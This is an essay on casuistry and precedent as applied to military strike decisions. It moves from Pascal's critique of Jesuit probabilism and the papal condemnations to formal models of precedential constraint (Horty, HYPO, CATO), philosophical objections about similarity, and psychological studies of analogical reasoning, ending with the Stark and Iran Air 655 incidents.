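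In the fifth letter, also in CCEL's edition, Pascal shows the monk applying the rule in a library. The narrator complains that he finds fasting hard, and the monk takes down Escobar's book, which excuses anyone who can't sleep without supper. The narrator admits that he could manage by having his snack in the morning and his supper at night, but the monk reads on and finds that nobody has to change the order of his meals. The monk then says that one serious scholar can make an opinion probable, that two scholars who disagree make both opinions probable, and that the reader may follow whichever suits him. When the narrator asks whether he believes one of the opinions he has just quoted, the monk says he doesn't, but that the narrator may safely follow it.

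Pascal applied this to killing in the thirteenth letter: "Do you wish to kill your man?- here is Lessius for you." A reader who would rather spare him can follow Vasquez, a Jesuit who thought it heathen to strike a man down for a blow on the cheek. The Jesuits had cited Vasquez in their defence. Pascal's reply, which seems to me decisive, is that a sound verdict restrains nobody if the reader is free to choose an unsound one instead.

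Counting authorities did not help much either. Lessius wrote that no casuist had contested the opinion about the slap, although Vasquez contested it. Compilers copied from one another, and Pascal's monk is glad when Diana, who was not a Jesuit, repeats Jesuit opinions, because it makes them look more widely held. Later probabilists tried to stop repetition from counting as support. The Catholic Encyclopedia sets the standard at five or six learned theologians who reached the opinion independently, and gives no weight to authors who merely collect others' opinions.

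### Directing the intention

The monk is proudest of a method called directing the intention. A man who wants revenge sins, but if he turns his mind to defending his honour, he may strike the same blow without sinning. One casuist let a gentleman who had been challenged to a duel go to the appointed field, provided he intended only to take a walk and to defend himself if attacked. Another, Sanchez, advised killing the enemy in secret where possible, since this spares the killer the danger of a duel and the enemy the sin of fighting one.

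This looks like the doctrine of double effect, but it lacks that doctrine's main restriction, which is that the harm must not be the means to the good end. An officer who bombs a rocket crew may foresee that a neighbour will die, but the neighbour's death does nothing to stop the rockets. The insulted gentleman restores his honour by means of the death, so he intends it, whatever else he has in mind. Pascal objected that "the intention of the wounder conveys no comfort to the wounded". A condition about intention is also nearly useless in a case library, because only the person who wants to kill can check whether he has met it.

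### What the popes condemned

Pope Alexander VII condemned the *Provincial Letters* in 1657. In 1665 and 1666 he also condemned 45 of the casuists' propositions, which Catholic Fidelity's *Sources of Catholic Dogma 1100-1200* lists in English. Most concern matters such as fasting, confession and church income, but four concern killing. They would have allowed a knight to accept a duel to avoid looking like a coward, a cleric to kill someone who threatened to slander his order, an innocent man to kill false witnesses and even the judge, and a husband to kill a wife caught in adultery.

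Innocent XI condemned 65 more propositions in 1679. One of them permitted an honourable man to kill someone who slapped him and ran away, and another permitted killing a thief to save a single gold piece. Two more allowed a man to use deadly force to defend property he only hoped to own and an inheritance that somebody was keeping from him. Innocent also rejected two propositions on abortion and three about wishing for a death or rejoicing in one. One of those three again relied on directing the intention, allowing a son to wish for his father's death if he wanted the inheritance and bore his father no ill will.

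An early English Protestant preface to the papal list, in the Distant Reader collection, presented the list as proof that casuists had taught these things. Belloc, in *Pascal's "Provincial Letters"*, still disputed that Pascal had exposed the Jesuits as teachers of bad morals. The lists name no authors, so they cannot show that Pascal quoted any particular Jesuit fairly. But they match his quotations closely, even in the details of the slap and the running away, so he can hardly have invented the doctrines.

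The popes also condemned some of the reasoning behind the verdicts. Innocent rejected the claim that a person always acts prudently when relying on any probability, however slight. Alexander had rejected the idea that a recent author's opinion counts as probable just because Rome has not yet condemned it. Neither pope banned probabilism itself. Condemning verdicts one at a time also left gaps, since a ban on killing over one gold piece did not settle whether a person could kill over a hundred.

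### Was the method at fault?

Jonsen and Toulmin blame misuse of the method rather than the method itself, as the title of *The Abuse of Casuistry* suggests. Vasquez supports their view, because he was also a casuist and judged the case of the slap correctly. Pascal also supports it in a way, because when he warns that these doctrines would end in murder over an apple, he relies on a case so clear that nobody needs a theory to judge it. But he also argues from the principle that no private person may take a life without both authority and justice, which would have stopped the chain of cases at the thief.

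Kenneth Kirk, the Anglican casuist whose test of real doubt Braun borrows, thought probabilism could be acceptable but objected to its use on "a passing fancy or prejudice". He wanted the casuist to be a person of good character who could tell such fancies from real doubts. Braun builds on this by placing casuistry within virtue ethics, which puts the character of the person deciding ahead of rules. He relies above all on prudence to keep the casuist from taking the most convenient answer. He also hopes analytical philosophers will check casuists' work from outside.

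If the safeguard is the casuist's character, as these replies suggest, then the same 20,000 cases are safe with one reader and dangerous with another, and nothing in the collection shows which reader is which. Some of the damage, though, came from bad record-keeping. Better editors could have prevented it by keeping Lessius's caution attached to his verdict, counting copied opinions only once, and refusing to let readers choose freely between contradictory rulings. Even then, a reader would have had to see for himself that a slap is unlike an attempt on his life, at a time when many of the people he respected did not.

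### The later manuals

Casuistry remained part of the training of priests. Hermann Busembaum's seventeenth-century handbook became the text for commentaries by Claude La Croix, Alphonsus Liguori and, in the nineteenth century, Anthony Ballerini, according to New Advent. Liguori defended probabilism in 1749 and 1755, but from about 1762 he required a lenient opinion to be as well supported as the strict one, or nearly so. His reputation grew until the church accepted that his word alone could make an opinion probable. Pascal had ridiculed this kind of reliance on a single serious scholar, although Liguori was a careful one.

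A priest who had memorised Liguori's verdicts could therefore act on them safely without being able to explain them. This was useful for ordinary sins, which recur. The long life of Busembaum's handbook suggests that teachers valued it, but doesn't show that their students could judge a case the book did not contain. Goffi compares casuistry to the training that turns someone who knows the rudiments of golf or billiards into a decent player. On that view, the cases are exercises, and memorising the answers does not give a student the practice they are meant to provide.

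The manuals also depended on the church to decide whose opinions counted. *Christian Moral Principles*, a later work of Catholic moral theology, describes a system in which only approved theologians, working within a settled body of teaching, could resolve a doubt. Once that system had largely disappeared, some Catholics began citing probabilism to support theologians who dissented from church teaching.

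## How much of a new case do past decisions settle?

Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, also work from huge collections of past decisions, but a judge who dislikes a binding precedent must still follow it or explain how the new case differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority a decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which judges made it give later judges good grounds for thinking it correct. It has practical authority if it helps make the law what it is, so that later judges must follow it even if they think it was a mistake.

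The probabilists held that a scholar's opinion could permit an action but not bind anyone. A common-law precedent is binding, so it could restrain an officer as well as reassure him. But no two strikes are alike, so an army that wanted its case library to work like precedent would have to know which new strikes each past decision covers.

### Rules, results and reasons

Suppose a commander allowed a strike on an identified fighter despite nearby civilians, and gave as his reason that the fighter was about to attack. On one account of precedent, his decision sets a rule, perhaps "a commander may strike when a threat is imminent", which governs every later case that fits it. Lawyers call the binding part of a judgment its *ratio decidendi*, or reason for deciding.

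Judges rarely state this rule explicitly, and when they do, later courts need not keep to the wording. In one famous case, the court held a manufacturer liable after a person fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The rule could cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if the maker is careless. Usually a lawyer has to read the whole judgment to work out how general the rule is, and sometimes even that does not settle it.

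Rules also need correcting when a case arises that their makers did not foresee. Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that laws need such correction because they are general and the matters they cover vary too much for a general rule to fit every case. He compares the correction to the soft lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which took the shape of the stone. Common-law judges correct a precedent by distinguishing it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. This narrows the old rule, within two limits. Judges may add conditions to the rule but not remove any, and the narrower rule must still support the original result. A later commander could therefore narrow the rule about imminent threats to cases where the intelligence is fresh, but not to cases where no civilians are near, because the original commander allowed a strike with civilians nearby.

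A rule hardly seems to bind judges if they can rewrite it whenever they find a good reason to. A second account avoids this problem by treating only the result of a past case as binding, not the stated rule. A precedent then controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. If the commander could strike with civilians nearby, he could also strike on the same grounds with no civilians there. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. This account is cautious, but it discards the commander's explanation for his decision.

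The philosopher John Horty uses the explanation for a decision without turning it into a rule. In his reason model, a decision shows which reasons the decision-maker ranked above others. The commander ranked an imminent threat above the presence of civilians, and later commanders may make any decision that does not reverse that ranking. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are really building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, rather than making and modifying rules. He also proves that this account constrains later courts in the same way as the one in which courts narrow rules within limits, although the two look quite different.

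### Factors in HYPO and CATO

To apply the result model or the reason model, we need a way to tell when one case is at least as strong as another. Horty took his method from two computer programs that generated arguments about American trade-secret law. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that the programmers could not compare cases simply by matching facts. In one line of cases, judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly like a car because all of them were dangerous without looking it, though nobody would group these things by everyday resemblance.

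Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built the first program, HYPO, in the 1980s. It described 33 cases along 13 dimensions. One was the number of outsiders a firm had told its secret, and a higher number favored the defendant. HYPO generated arguments for both sides but did not decide cases. It cited a precedent for one side, distinguished that precedent and cited counterexamples for the other, then gave the first side's rebuttal.

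Ashley and Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It covered 148 cases and replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, thirteen for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, deception by the defendant helps the plaintiff, and disclosure of the secret to outsiders helps the defendant.

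CATO taught students that many differences between two cases are useless as distinctions. If the new case is even stronger for the plaintiff than the precedent he cites, the defendant gains nothing by pointing that out. CATO also taught students to play down a distinction. For example, if the defendant in the precedent used bribery to get a secret and the defendant in the new case lied to get one, the plaintiff could reply that both used questionable means. CATO grouped its factors under broader headings of this kind so that students could find such replies.

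### Two tests for a new case

For each precedent, W is the set of factors that favoured the winning side, and L is the set that favoured the losing side. R is the part of W that the decision-maker considered enough to outweigh L. In the new case, Fw is the set of factors that favour the side that won the precedent, and Fl is the set that favour the side that lost it. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

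- **Result model:** the precedent settles the new case if W ⊆ Fw and Fl ⊆ L.
- **Reason model:** the precedent settles the new case if R ⊆ Fw and Fl ⊆ L.

Under either test, the new case must have no factor favoring the losing side that was absent from the precedent. The result model also requires the new case to have every factor that favored the winner, while the reason model requires only those the decision-maker relied on. If he relied on all of them, the two tests are the same.

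Horty's own definition is based on consistency. A decision ranks R, alone or with more factors for the winner, above L or any part of L. A precedent forces an outcome if the opposite outcome would rank two of these sets in the reverse order. Prakken proved in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that the short test gives the same answers as long as the existing decisions are consistent with one another.

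### Two precedents and 64 possible cases

Suppose a case library uses six factors. Three favour a strike: an identified fighter (s1), an imminent threat (s2) and a high-value target (s3). Three oppose it: civilians present (n1), stale intelligence (n2) and a chance to capture the target (n3). Each factor can be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible cases.

The library contains two precedents. In precedent A, with factors s1, s2 and n1, a commander allowed the strike because the threat was imminent. In precedent B, with factors s1, s3, n1 and n2, another commander forbade it because the intelligence was stale. In this example, a permission allows an officer to strike but does not require it.

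Under the result model, A settles a new case only if s1 and s2 (an imminent threat) are present and n2 and n3 are absent. Since s3 (a high-value target) and n1 (civilians) can each be present or absent, A settles 2 × 2 = 4 cases. B settles a new case if n1 and n2 are present and s2 is absent. Since s1, s3 and n3 can each be present or absent, B settles 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. No case falls under both precedents, because A requires s2 and B excludes it, so together they settle 12 of the 64 cases.

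Under the reason model, the only factor in favour that a new case must share with A is s2. Factors s1, s3 and n1 can each be present or absent, so A settles 8 cases. The only factor against that a new case must share with B is n2. Factors s1, s3, n1 and n3 can each be present or absent, so B settles 16 cases, and the total rises to 24.

| Model | Strike allowed by A | Strike forbidden by B | Left open |
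|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 4 | 8 | 52 |
| Reason model | 8 | 16 | 40 |

Recording the reason for each decision has doubled the library's reach. The National Commission's members agreed on their verdicts but never on their reasons, so a library built from such agreement would have to use the result model.

Settling more cases is also risky. None of the four extra cases that A settles under the reason model has an identified fighter. The commander in A had an identified fighter but cited only the imminent threat. If he thought that an imminent threat justifies killing whoever poses it, the four results match his judgment. If he left out the identification because he took it for granted, the library allows strikes that he would have refused.

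Some of the 40 open cases are easy. Suppose a building contains civilians, no fighter, no threat and nothing of value. Neither precedent forbids bombing it, because the decision in B depended on the intelligence being stale, and here it is good. The library lacks a paradigm, such as the refugee camp that an army may not bomb, but a paradigm settles little in these models. Nothing in the refugee camp case favours an attack, so its verdict carries over only to other cases where nothing does. A hard case, in which one side won against several opposing factors, settles many more. The paradigms at the front of Jonsen's line give casuists certainty, but most of the guidance for doubtful cases has to come from decisions that people were less sure about.

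When an open case lies between two precedents, neither model determines which is closer. Suppose all six factors are present. The case differs from A in two ways, because the intelligence is stale and capture is possible, and from B in one, because the threat is imminent. Having fewer differences doesn't make B closer, since an imminent threat may matter more than the other two differences. Prakken proved that whenever two precedents with opposite outcomes both have relevant differences from the new case, neither set of differences contains the other, so the models cannot rank them. The formal models therefore do not resolve disputes like the one Arras discussed over anencephaly.

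A longer list of factors leaves much more unsettled. CATO's 26 factors allow more than 67 million combinations. Under the result model, a precedent with two factors on each side settles 8,192 of them, and 148 such precedents would settle less than 2 per cent even if none overlapped. Bench-Capon doubts that all the cases courts have ever decided would settle every possible conflict. The share of actual disputes settled would be higher, because most combinations never come to court. Researchers later tested how well a version of HYPO, which does not require *a fortiori* strength, predicted verdicts. It was right in 127 cases, wrong in 9 and made no prediction in 50.

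### A sign of surrender

Now suppose the man on the roof is waving something white. Nobody thought of this when they drew up the list, so the library needs a new opposing factor, n4, a sign of surrender. That makes 128 possible cases, 64 of which contain n4.

Precedent A settles none of the 64 cases with n4. It applies to a new case only if every factor against striking in that case was also present in A, and the commander in A never had to weigh a sign of surrender. We know that he ranked an imminent threat above the presence of civilians, but not how he would have ranked it against a sign of surrender. Precedent B can still forbid a strike, because its commander thought that stale intelligence outweighed the identification and the value of the target, and a sign of surrender only adds to the case against striking. B settles 16 of the 64 cases under the reason model and 8 under the result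 model.

An unforeseen factor in favour of a strike has the opposite effect. Suppose the man is about to cross a border beyond which nobody can reach him (s4). Precedent B settles none of the cases with this factor, because its commander never weighed a last chance to strike. Precedent A still allows a strike wherever it did before, because the new factor adds to the reasons for striking.

A precedent thus settles a new case only if the case has at least the factors that favoured the winning side and no new factor for the losing side. This is a good safeguard when the precedent permits killing, because an officer cannot use an old approval to ignore something that nobody considered when giving it. But he can escape an old prohibition just as easily by finding one new consideration in favour of killing, and the casuists who ruled on the slap were good at finding such considerations.

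The library does not yield the opposite verdict in either situation. When A stops applying, the white flag does not make the strike forbidden under the library, so the officer must rely on the separate rule that protects people who surrender, or on his own judgment.

### Distinguishing and overruling

In the reason model, a later commander may distinguish a precedent, and so decide the other way, if the new case lacks part of the reason for the earlier decision or contains an opposing factor that the earlier case did not. He may not rely on a factor that was already present in the earlier case. If he refused a strike like the one in A just because of the civilians, he would be saying that A was wrongly decided.

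Suppose the next case resembles A except that soldiers could capture the man (s1, s2, n1, n3), and the commander forbids the strike for that reason. He has distinguished A, which still governs all the cases it governed before. His decision also becomes precedent C, which ranks a chance of capture above an identified fighter and an imminent threat together. C settles 16 of the original 64 cases, four of which B had already settled, so the library now covers 36. Distinguishing gradually fills in the open cases in this way, because each decision that earlier precedents left open constrains later ones.

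Overruling means declaring that a precedent was wrong and no longer binds. If a higher authority overruled A, the eight cases it settled would become open again, unless the new decision ranked the reasons the other way. Courts restrict this power much more tightly than the power to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the English Court of Appeal, which could not overrule the House of Lords but could distinguish its decisions. Appeal courts can often overrule their own past decisions, but generally only if those decisions are found plainly wrong or meet some similar test. An army could likewise let a lieutenant distinguish a general's ruling but let only another general overrule it.

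A judge who dislikes a precedent may be tempted to distinguish it on a trivial ground, such as that the earlier case concerned land and the new one concerns jewellery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he must treat the earlier decision as correct and ask whether the difference gives him a better argument against its outcome than the original facts did. If land raises no special considerations, he must follow the precedent. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons, and it is certainly hard to say how strong a new argument must be to justify departing from a decision the judge already thinks mistaken.

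The philosopher Norbert Paulo defends casuistry against the charge that it is merely conservative and can't change. He argues that casuists, like common-law judges, should generally be faithful to their paradigms but may distinguish or overrule them. Seventeenth-century popes did something close to overruling when they condemned the casuists' permissions to kill.

The power to overrule a bad precedent is a weaker answer to Arras, who asked what basis a casuist has for criticising a convention he shares. It is useless to people who do not see that the precedent is bad. Common-law judges are at least answerable to higher courts and legislatures. The casuists answered to the popes, who took decades to act. A casuist working alone has no such authority above him, and if he can overrule whatever he likes, his paradigms do not bind him.

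Distinguishing can make a collection worse as well as better. When Lessius excused some killings of thieves despite the rule in Exodus, he in effect distinguished the rule by adding a circumstance it did not mention. Each later step, from theft to a slap and from a slap to an insult, could likewise have passed a test of consistency, because it concerned a case that earlier verdicts had left open. Since the models only prevent a decision-maker from contradicting the record, he can still extend it badly, and his decision then counts as much as any other.

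Past decisions can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade-secret law in which a court decides for the defendant although the plaintiff's case is stronger than one that another plaintiff won. A later case can then fall under both decisions, which require opposite outcomes. Prakken points out that under Horty's original definition, a single contradiction forces both outcomes in every case, including unrelated ones. Diana's 20,000 cases would have been useless under that definition. Logicians have since generalised the reason model so that an inconsistent collection still gives sensible guidance.

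### What the models take as given

All of this counting began with a finished list of factors. In trade-secret law, experts drew the list from decided cases, and it grew as they read more of them. HYPO had no dimension for products that competitors could reverse-engineer, while CATO has one factor for such products and another for rivals who have actually reverse-engineered them. The list also keeps out trivial distinctions, since a judge can't distinguish a case by the day of the week if the day is not a factor. But whoever leaves something off the list has decided that it does not matter, and the models cannot correct that decision if it is wrong.

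Factors that are either present or absent are poorly suited to judging proportionality. "Civilians present" applies whether there is one civilian or fifty, so precedent A would allow a strike that killed fifty people even if the original one had endangered only one. HYPO's dimensions handle this better. If A recorded two civilians, it would apply to a case with one or two but not to a case with three. Prakken shows that such a model needs only the direction in which a case gets stronger, not the point at which a number starts to favour one side. However, each precedent then settles even fewer new cases.

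An absent factor can also be ambiguous. If a record does not mention civilians, there may have been none, or nobody may have looked. Horty suggests deciding for each factor whether its absence should count for the other side. Nobody has counted the families at the house near the market, so an officer would want the library to distinguish "none reported" from "none there".

Even with a perfect list of factors, someone must judge which ones are present in a new case. This is called factor ascription, and in CATO a human analyst did it before the program started. Bench-Capon notes that users cannot dispute the analyst's choices within such a system. In later work by Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus, a prediction program was right about 92 per cent of the time when people supplied the factors. When another program had to find the factors in written summaries of the cases, the combined accuracy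 was closer to 70 per cent.

Language models may be able to take over some of this work. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's 26 factors in the internal activity of three small models, using short passages that another model had written, each built around one factor. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from this activity whether a passage contained a given factor. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the models may have been responding to wording rather than to the legal pattern behind it. Real case files also contain many factors at once and facts that the parties dispute. Experts still had to supply the list of factors.

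Which precedent applies depends on how the officer describes the house. If he counts the rocket commander as an identified fighter of high value but not as an imminent threat, and accepts that families are present, that a four-day-old sighting is stale and that soldiers could capture the man, precedent B forbids the strike. If he decides that a man who commands a rocket crew is an imminent threat even at home, neither B nor A applies, and he has no precedent to follow. If he also decides that four days is recent enough and that sending soldiers to the door is too dangerous to count as a chance of capture, precedent A allows him to bomb the house.

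## Who or what sees that a past case is relevant?

The officer at the house near the market got three different answers from the same two precedents, depending on how he described the facts. More precedents would not have solved his problem, because each would have resembled his situation in some ways and differed from it in others. The central objection to case libraries is that any two situations are alike in countless ways, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter, and a person who can do that may hardly need the library.

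### Goodman on similarity

Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) argues that likeness depends on who is comparing and why. When looking at luggage at an airport, a spectator notices shape, size and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so each would pick out different bags as the most alike. Similarly, a pilot might group the attack on the house with attacks on other three-storey buildings, a military lawyer with other attacks on fighters at home, and a relief worker with other attacks on families.

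Goodman's argument implies that a stored case has no nearest neighbours until someone chooses the features to compare and decides how much each one matters. Making those choices is already much of the judging. The verdict on the stored case may still be right, and people may still learn from it.

One reply, which *Two Conceptions of Similarity* draws from the philosopher David Lewis, is that only some properties make things alike. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but that does not make them at all similar. This rules out the most absurd likenesses but helps the officer less, because being three storeys high is a real property of a building and still has little to do with whether he may kill the people inside.

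Lawyers have had the same argument. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, discuss a 1914 California case in which the court held the owner of an elevator to the high standard of care required of common carriers such as railways. A commentator found the analogy "evident", because passengers in both entrust their lives to the operator. Sceptics such as Larry Alexander and the judge Richard Posner would answer that the reasoning rested entirely on this point about safety, not on the analogy, much as Arras held that casuists need principles to tell which resemblances matter.

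If the sceptics are right, an army could store the principles and discard the cases. In *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, Sherwin (1999) gives reasons for keeping the cases that do not depend on analogy having rational force. Past cases provide a large amount of data and the combined work of many judges, and the habit of following them corrects a judge's tendency to discount earlier decisions. Following past cases also slows change, which helps only if the early decisions were mostly good.

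### McDowell and Dancy

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify virtue. However carefully a thoughtful person wrote down what virtue requires, a case would eventually turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck him as wrong, even though he had not changed his mind. McDowell held that a good person has a reliable sensitivity to what a situation demands.

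McDowell also uses an example from Wittgenstein that applies to the cases a casuist might offer instead of rules. A teacher shows a pupil how to count in twos. The pupil does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is going on as before. No finite set of examples rules out his way of continuing. The rest of us continue alike because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. Similarly, the instruction to decide the next case "in the same way" as a stored one works only for readers who already share the sensibility of the people who decided the stored case. The casuists who went from the thief to the slap also believed they were going on in the same way.

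The argument is weaker as a prediction than as a point of logic, because nearly every child learns to count in twos from very few examples. Whether readers can correctly extend judged cases about killing to new ones depends on how much they already share, and no philosopher can settle that in advance.

Jonathan Dancy objects that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I then learn that you stole it from the library, he argues, I have no reason to return it to you, not even one that is outweighed.

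This is a more serious problem for the formal models of precedent than Goodman's argument is, because in those models each factor always favours the same side. In the six-factor library, "high-value target" counted for a strike. Suppose the rocket commander has begun secret talks and is the only man whose crews would obey an order to stop firing. His importance is now a reason to leave him alive. On Dancy's view, then, an officer could correctly identify a feature that mattered in a past case, recognise it in the present one, and still not know whether it favours a strike. Dancy grants that past cases show what importance a feature can have, which is useful to someone who can tell whether it has that importance in the present case.

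The designer of a library could split the factor in two, one for commanders who will go on fighting and another for commanders who may stop. This often works, but the designer must first see the need for it. Some features may also always count in the same direction. It is hard to think of a case in which the presence of a sleeping child is a reason to bomb a house, and Dancy allows that there may be some reasons of this kind. His argument therefore does little to weaken the prohibitions at the front of a casuist's line of cases, and more to weaken verdicts about rank, timing and opportunity.

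### Recorded reasons and a test for consistency

Storing a verdict with its reason gives it some protection against all three philosophers' objections. If the entry on the rocket commander reads "strike allowed because his death would stop the rockets", a reader who knows about the talks can see that the reason no longer applies. He still has to interpret the reason, but it narrows what he has to look for.

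The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar proposed a way to test whether a difference between two cases matters. Norbert Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains it with their example of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis. Baalsrud collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The mother decided with great reluctance that they must give him up, because the Germans would murder the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. She could not bear the thought of that family surrendering Marius, and she could not find a morally relevant difference between the two young men. The family resolved to save Jan.

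Campbell and Kumar break this into steps. A person has quick, emotional responses to two cases. On reflection she notices that the cases are alike but her responses are not, and looks for a difference between the cases that would explain this. She then checks whether the difference moves her. If it does not, she feels the inconsistency, and either revises the response she is less sure of or proposes another difference and tests it on a new case. Peter Singer did this with his well-known comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving abroad. He added idle bystanders to the pond case to answer the objection that many other people could help the starving child.

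The officer could apply the same test to the house by supposing that the families upstairs belonged to his own soldiers. If he would then wait for a better look, he has to explain why he is not waiting now. He could answer that these are not his soldiers' families, and then ask himself whether that difference changes what he may do to people who have done nothing.

The test has limits, several of which Paulo acknowledges. It needs a second case, which somebody must remember or invent. It doesn't help with a real dilemma, such as that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Both responses were right, so he had no inconsistency to remove. The result may also depend on whom a group counts as its own. Marius's mother could see Jan as a boy like her son partly because he was Norwegian. She could also have become consistent by concluding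 that the family in Oslo ought to hand over Marius.

Paulo therefore builds the test into a fuller method borrowed from the common law. The casuist describes the case, states the moral question, reasons about it, and draws a tentative rule that governs later cases until someone distinguishes it. The rule includes only some of the circumstances, but the full description stays on file so that a later reader can check whether a reason that favoured an act in the first case has a different role in the new one. This is a sensible answer to Dancy and a good argument for long entries. But Paulo concedes that a casuist must already have some idea of what is morally relevant even to describe a case, so the method improves a judgment of relevance that somebody has already begun to make.

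### How often people notice a useful case

The remaining reply is that people learn what is relevant from examples, without a definition, as they learn most things. Psychologists have tested a simple version of this claim.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Some students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass. He divided his army and sent a small group down each road, and they all arrived together.

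In one experiment, 47 students read the story, learned that it might contain a hint, and could look back at it while they worked. Of these, 76 per cent found the solution or part of it. Another 45 read a version in which the general divided his army in the same way, but only to put on an impressive parade for a dictator, and 49 per cent succeeded. Among 50 students who read no story, 8 per cent did. Reading a story helped a great deal, and it helped more when the general's problem was closer to the one the students had to solve.

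All the students given a story had been told that it might help. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. About nine in ten solved the tumour problem when given a hint, but only about one in five did without it, although they had memorised the same story. An officer who has studied a case library is like the students without the hint, because nobody will tell him when Grdelica is relevant.

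The fortress and tumour problems are extremely different on the surface. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that novices often use earlier examples as guides within one subject, such as statistics or programming, but mostly fail to do so when the old and new problems come from different fields and look different. Strikes tend to look alike, so officers should recall relevant cases more often than the students did. Their danger is being reminded of a case only because it looks the same. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) still describe abundant laboratory evidence that deep principles rarely bring a past case to mind, although the history of science contains many distant analogies that led to discoveries.

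Reading two stories with the same solution made people more likely to use it on a later problem without a hint. That supports the idea that examples can teach relevance, particularly if a teacher has students compare them. But the effect disappeared when other researchers put six minutes and a change of setting between the stories and the problem.

### What experts see

Experts sort problems differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 problems from a physics textbook to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates, and asked them to group the problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put problems about springs in one group and problems about inclined planes in another. The doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when one involved a spring and another an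 inclined plane.

The sample was small, but the finding fits what lawyers report about their own work. A layperson would see no connection between the snail in the ginger beer and a defective car, but according to Schauer and Spellman, an expert in negligence law would see it almost at once, because a buyer can't inspect the workings of a car, just as a buyer can't see through a dark glass bottle. An American free-speech lawyer would likewise connect Nazi marchers with the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s, because officials tried to keep both off the streets for their views.

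Schauer and Spellman use this to answer the sceptics. They agree that a principle must connect the two cases, but they think the lawyer moves directly from one case to the other, much as a chess master sees a move, without first retrieving the principle and then applying it. They also find no evidence that anyone is an expert in analogy in general. Legal training teaches people to see legal similarities, and this skill does not carry over to other fields. Practice with medical cases would presumably do little to help an officer recognise targets.

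In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how people decide quickly by interviewing 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. The commanders described comparing two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of 156 decision points. Usually they recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one thing to do, imagined how it would go, and did it unless they foresaw a problem. They seldom mentioned a particular earlier fire. Their experience seems to have merged into a sense of what is typical, so that they noticed at once when something did not fit.

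This finding is close to what Aristotle meant by experience giving people an eye for particulars, and it counts against the idea that experts carry a case library in their heads. But it rests on what commanders remembered afterwards and does not measure how often they were right. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more suspicious of intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. A fire commander sees dozens of buildings burn and soon finds out whether he was right, whereas a warship's captain may never face an attacking aircraft, or may face one only once in his career.

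Physics and firefighting also have the advantage that an answer can turn out to be plainly wrong. Chi and her colleagues could recognise a good sorting because physicists agree on the laws. An officer who kills people in a doubtful case may never learn who they were, and other officers may disagree about whether he was right even when the facts are known.

### The Stark and Iran Air 655

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The ship did not fire back. On 3 July 1988, in the same waters, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people, which the crew mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. One possible explanation is that the captain, Will Rogers, fired because he remembered the *Stark* and drew the wrong lesson from it.

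The official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports much less than that. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, listed sixteen grounds on which Rogers mainly based his decision. The fourteenth reads, in full, "The Stark incident." Fogarty also included the thought of the *Stark* among the human factors that anyone judging the decision must consider. But the list of indicators that Rogers recalled does not include it, although one item is missing from the public version. The officer who advised him on air threats did not name the *Stark* among the five influences on his own judgment. We can conclude that the investigators thought it was on the captain's mind, but not that it affected his decision. They also found that nobody had been culpable, and a recent disaster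 helps make a mistake look reasonable.

The *Stark* had a clearer influence through the rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that commanders in the Gulf received revised rules because of it. The new rules made clear that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. A judged case had become a rule, which could affect what the crew of the *Vincennes* did even if none of them remembered the case or noticed that it was relevant.

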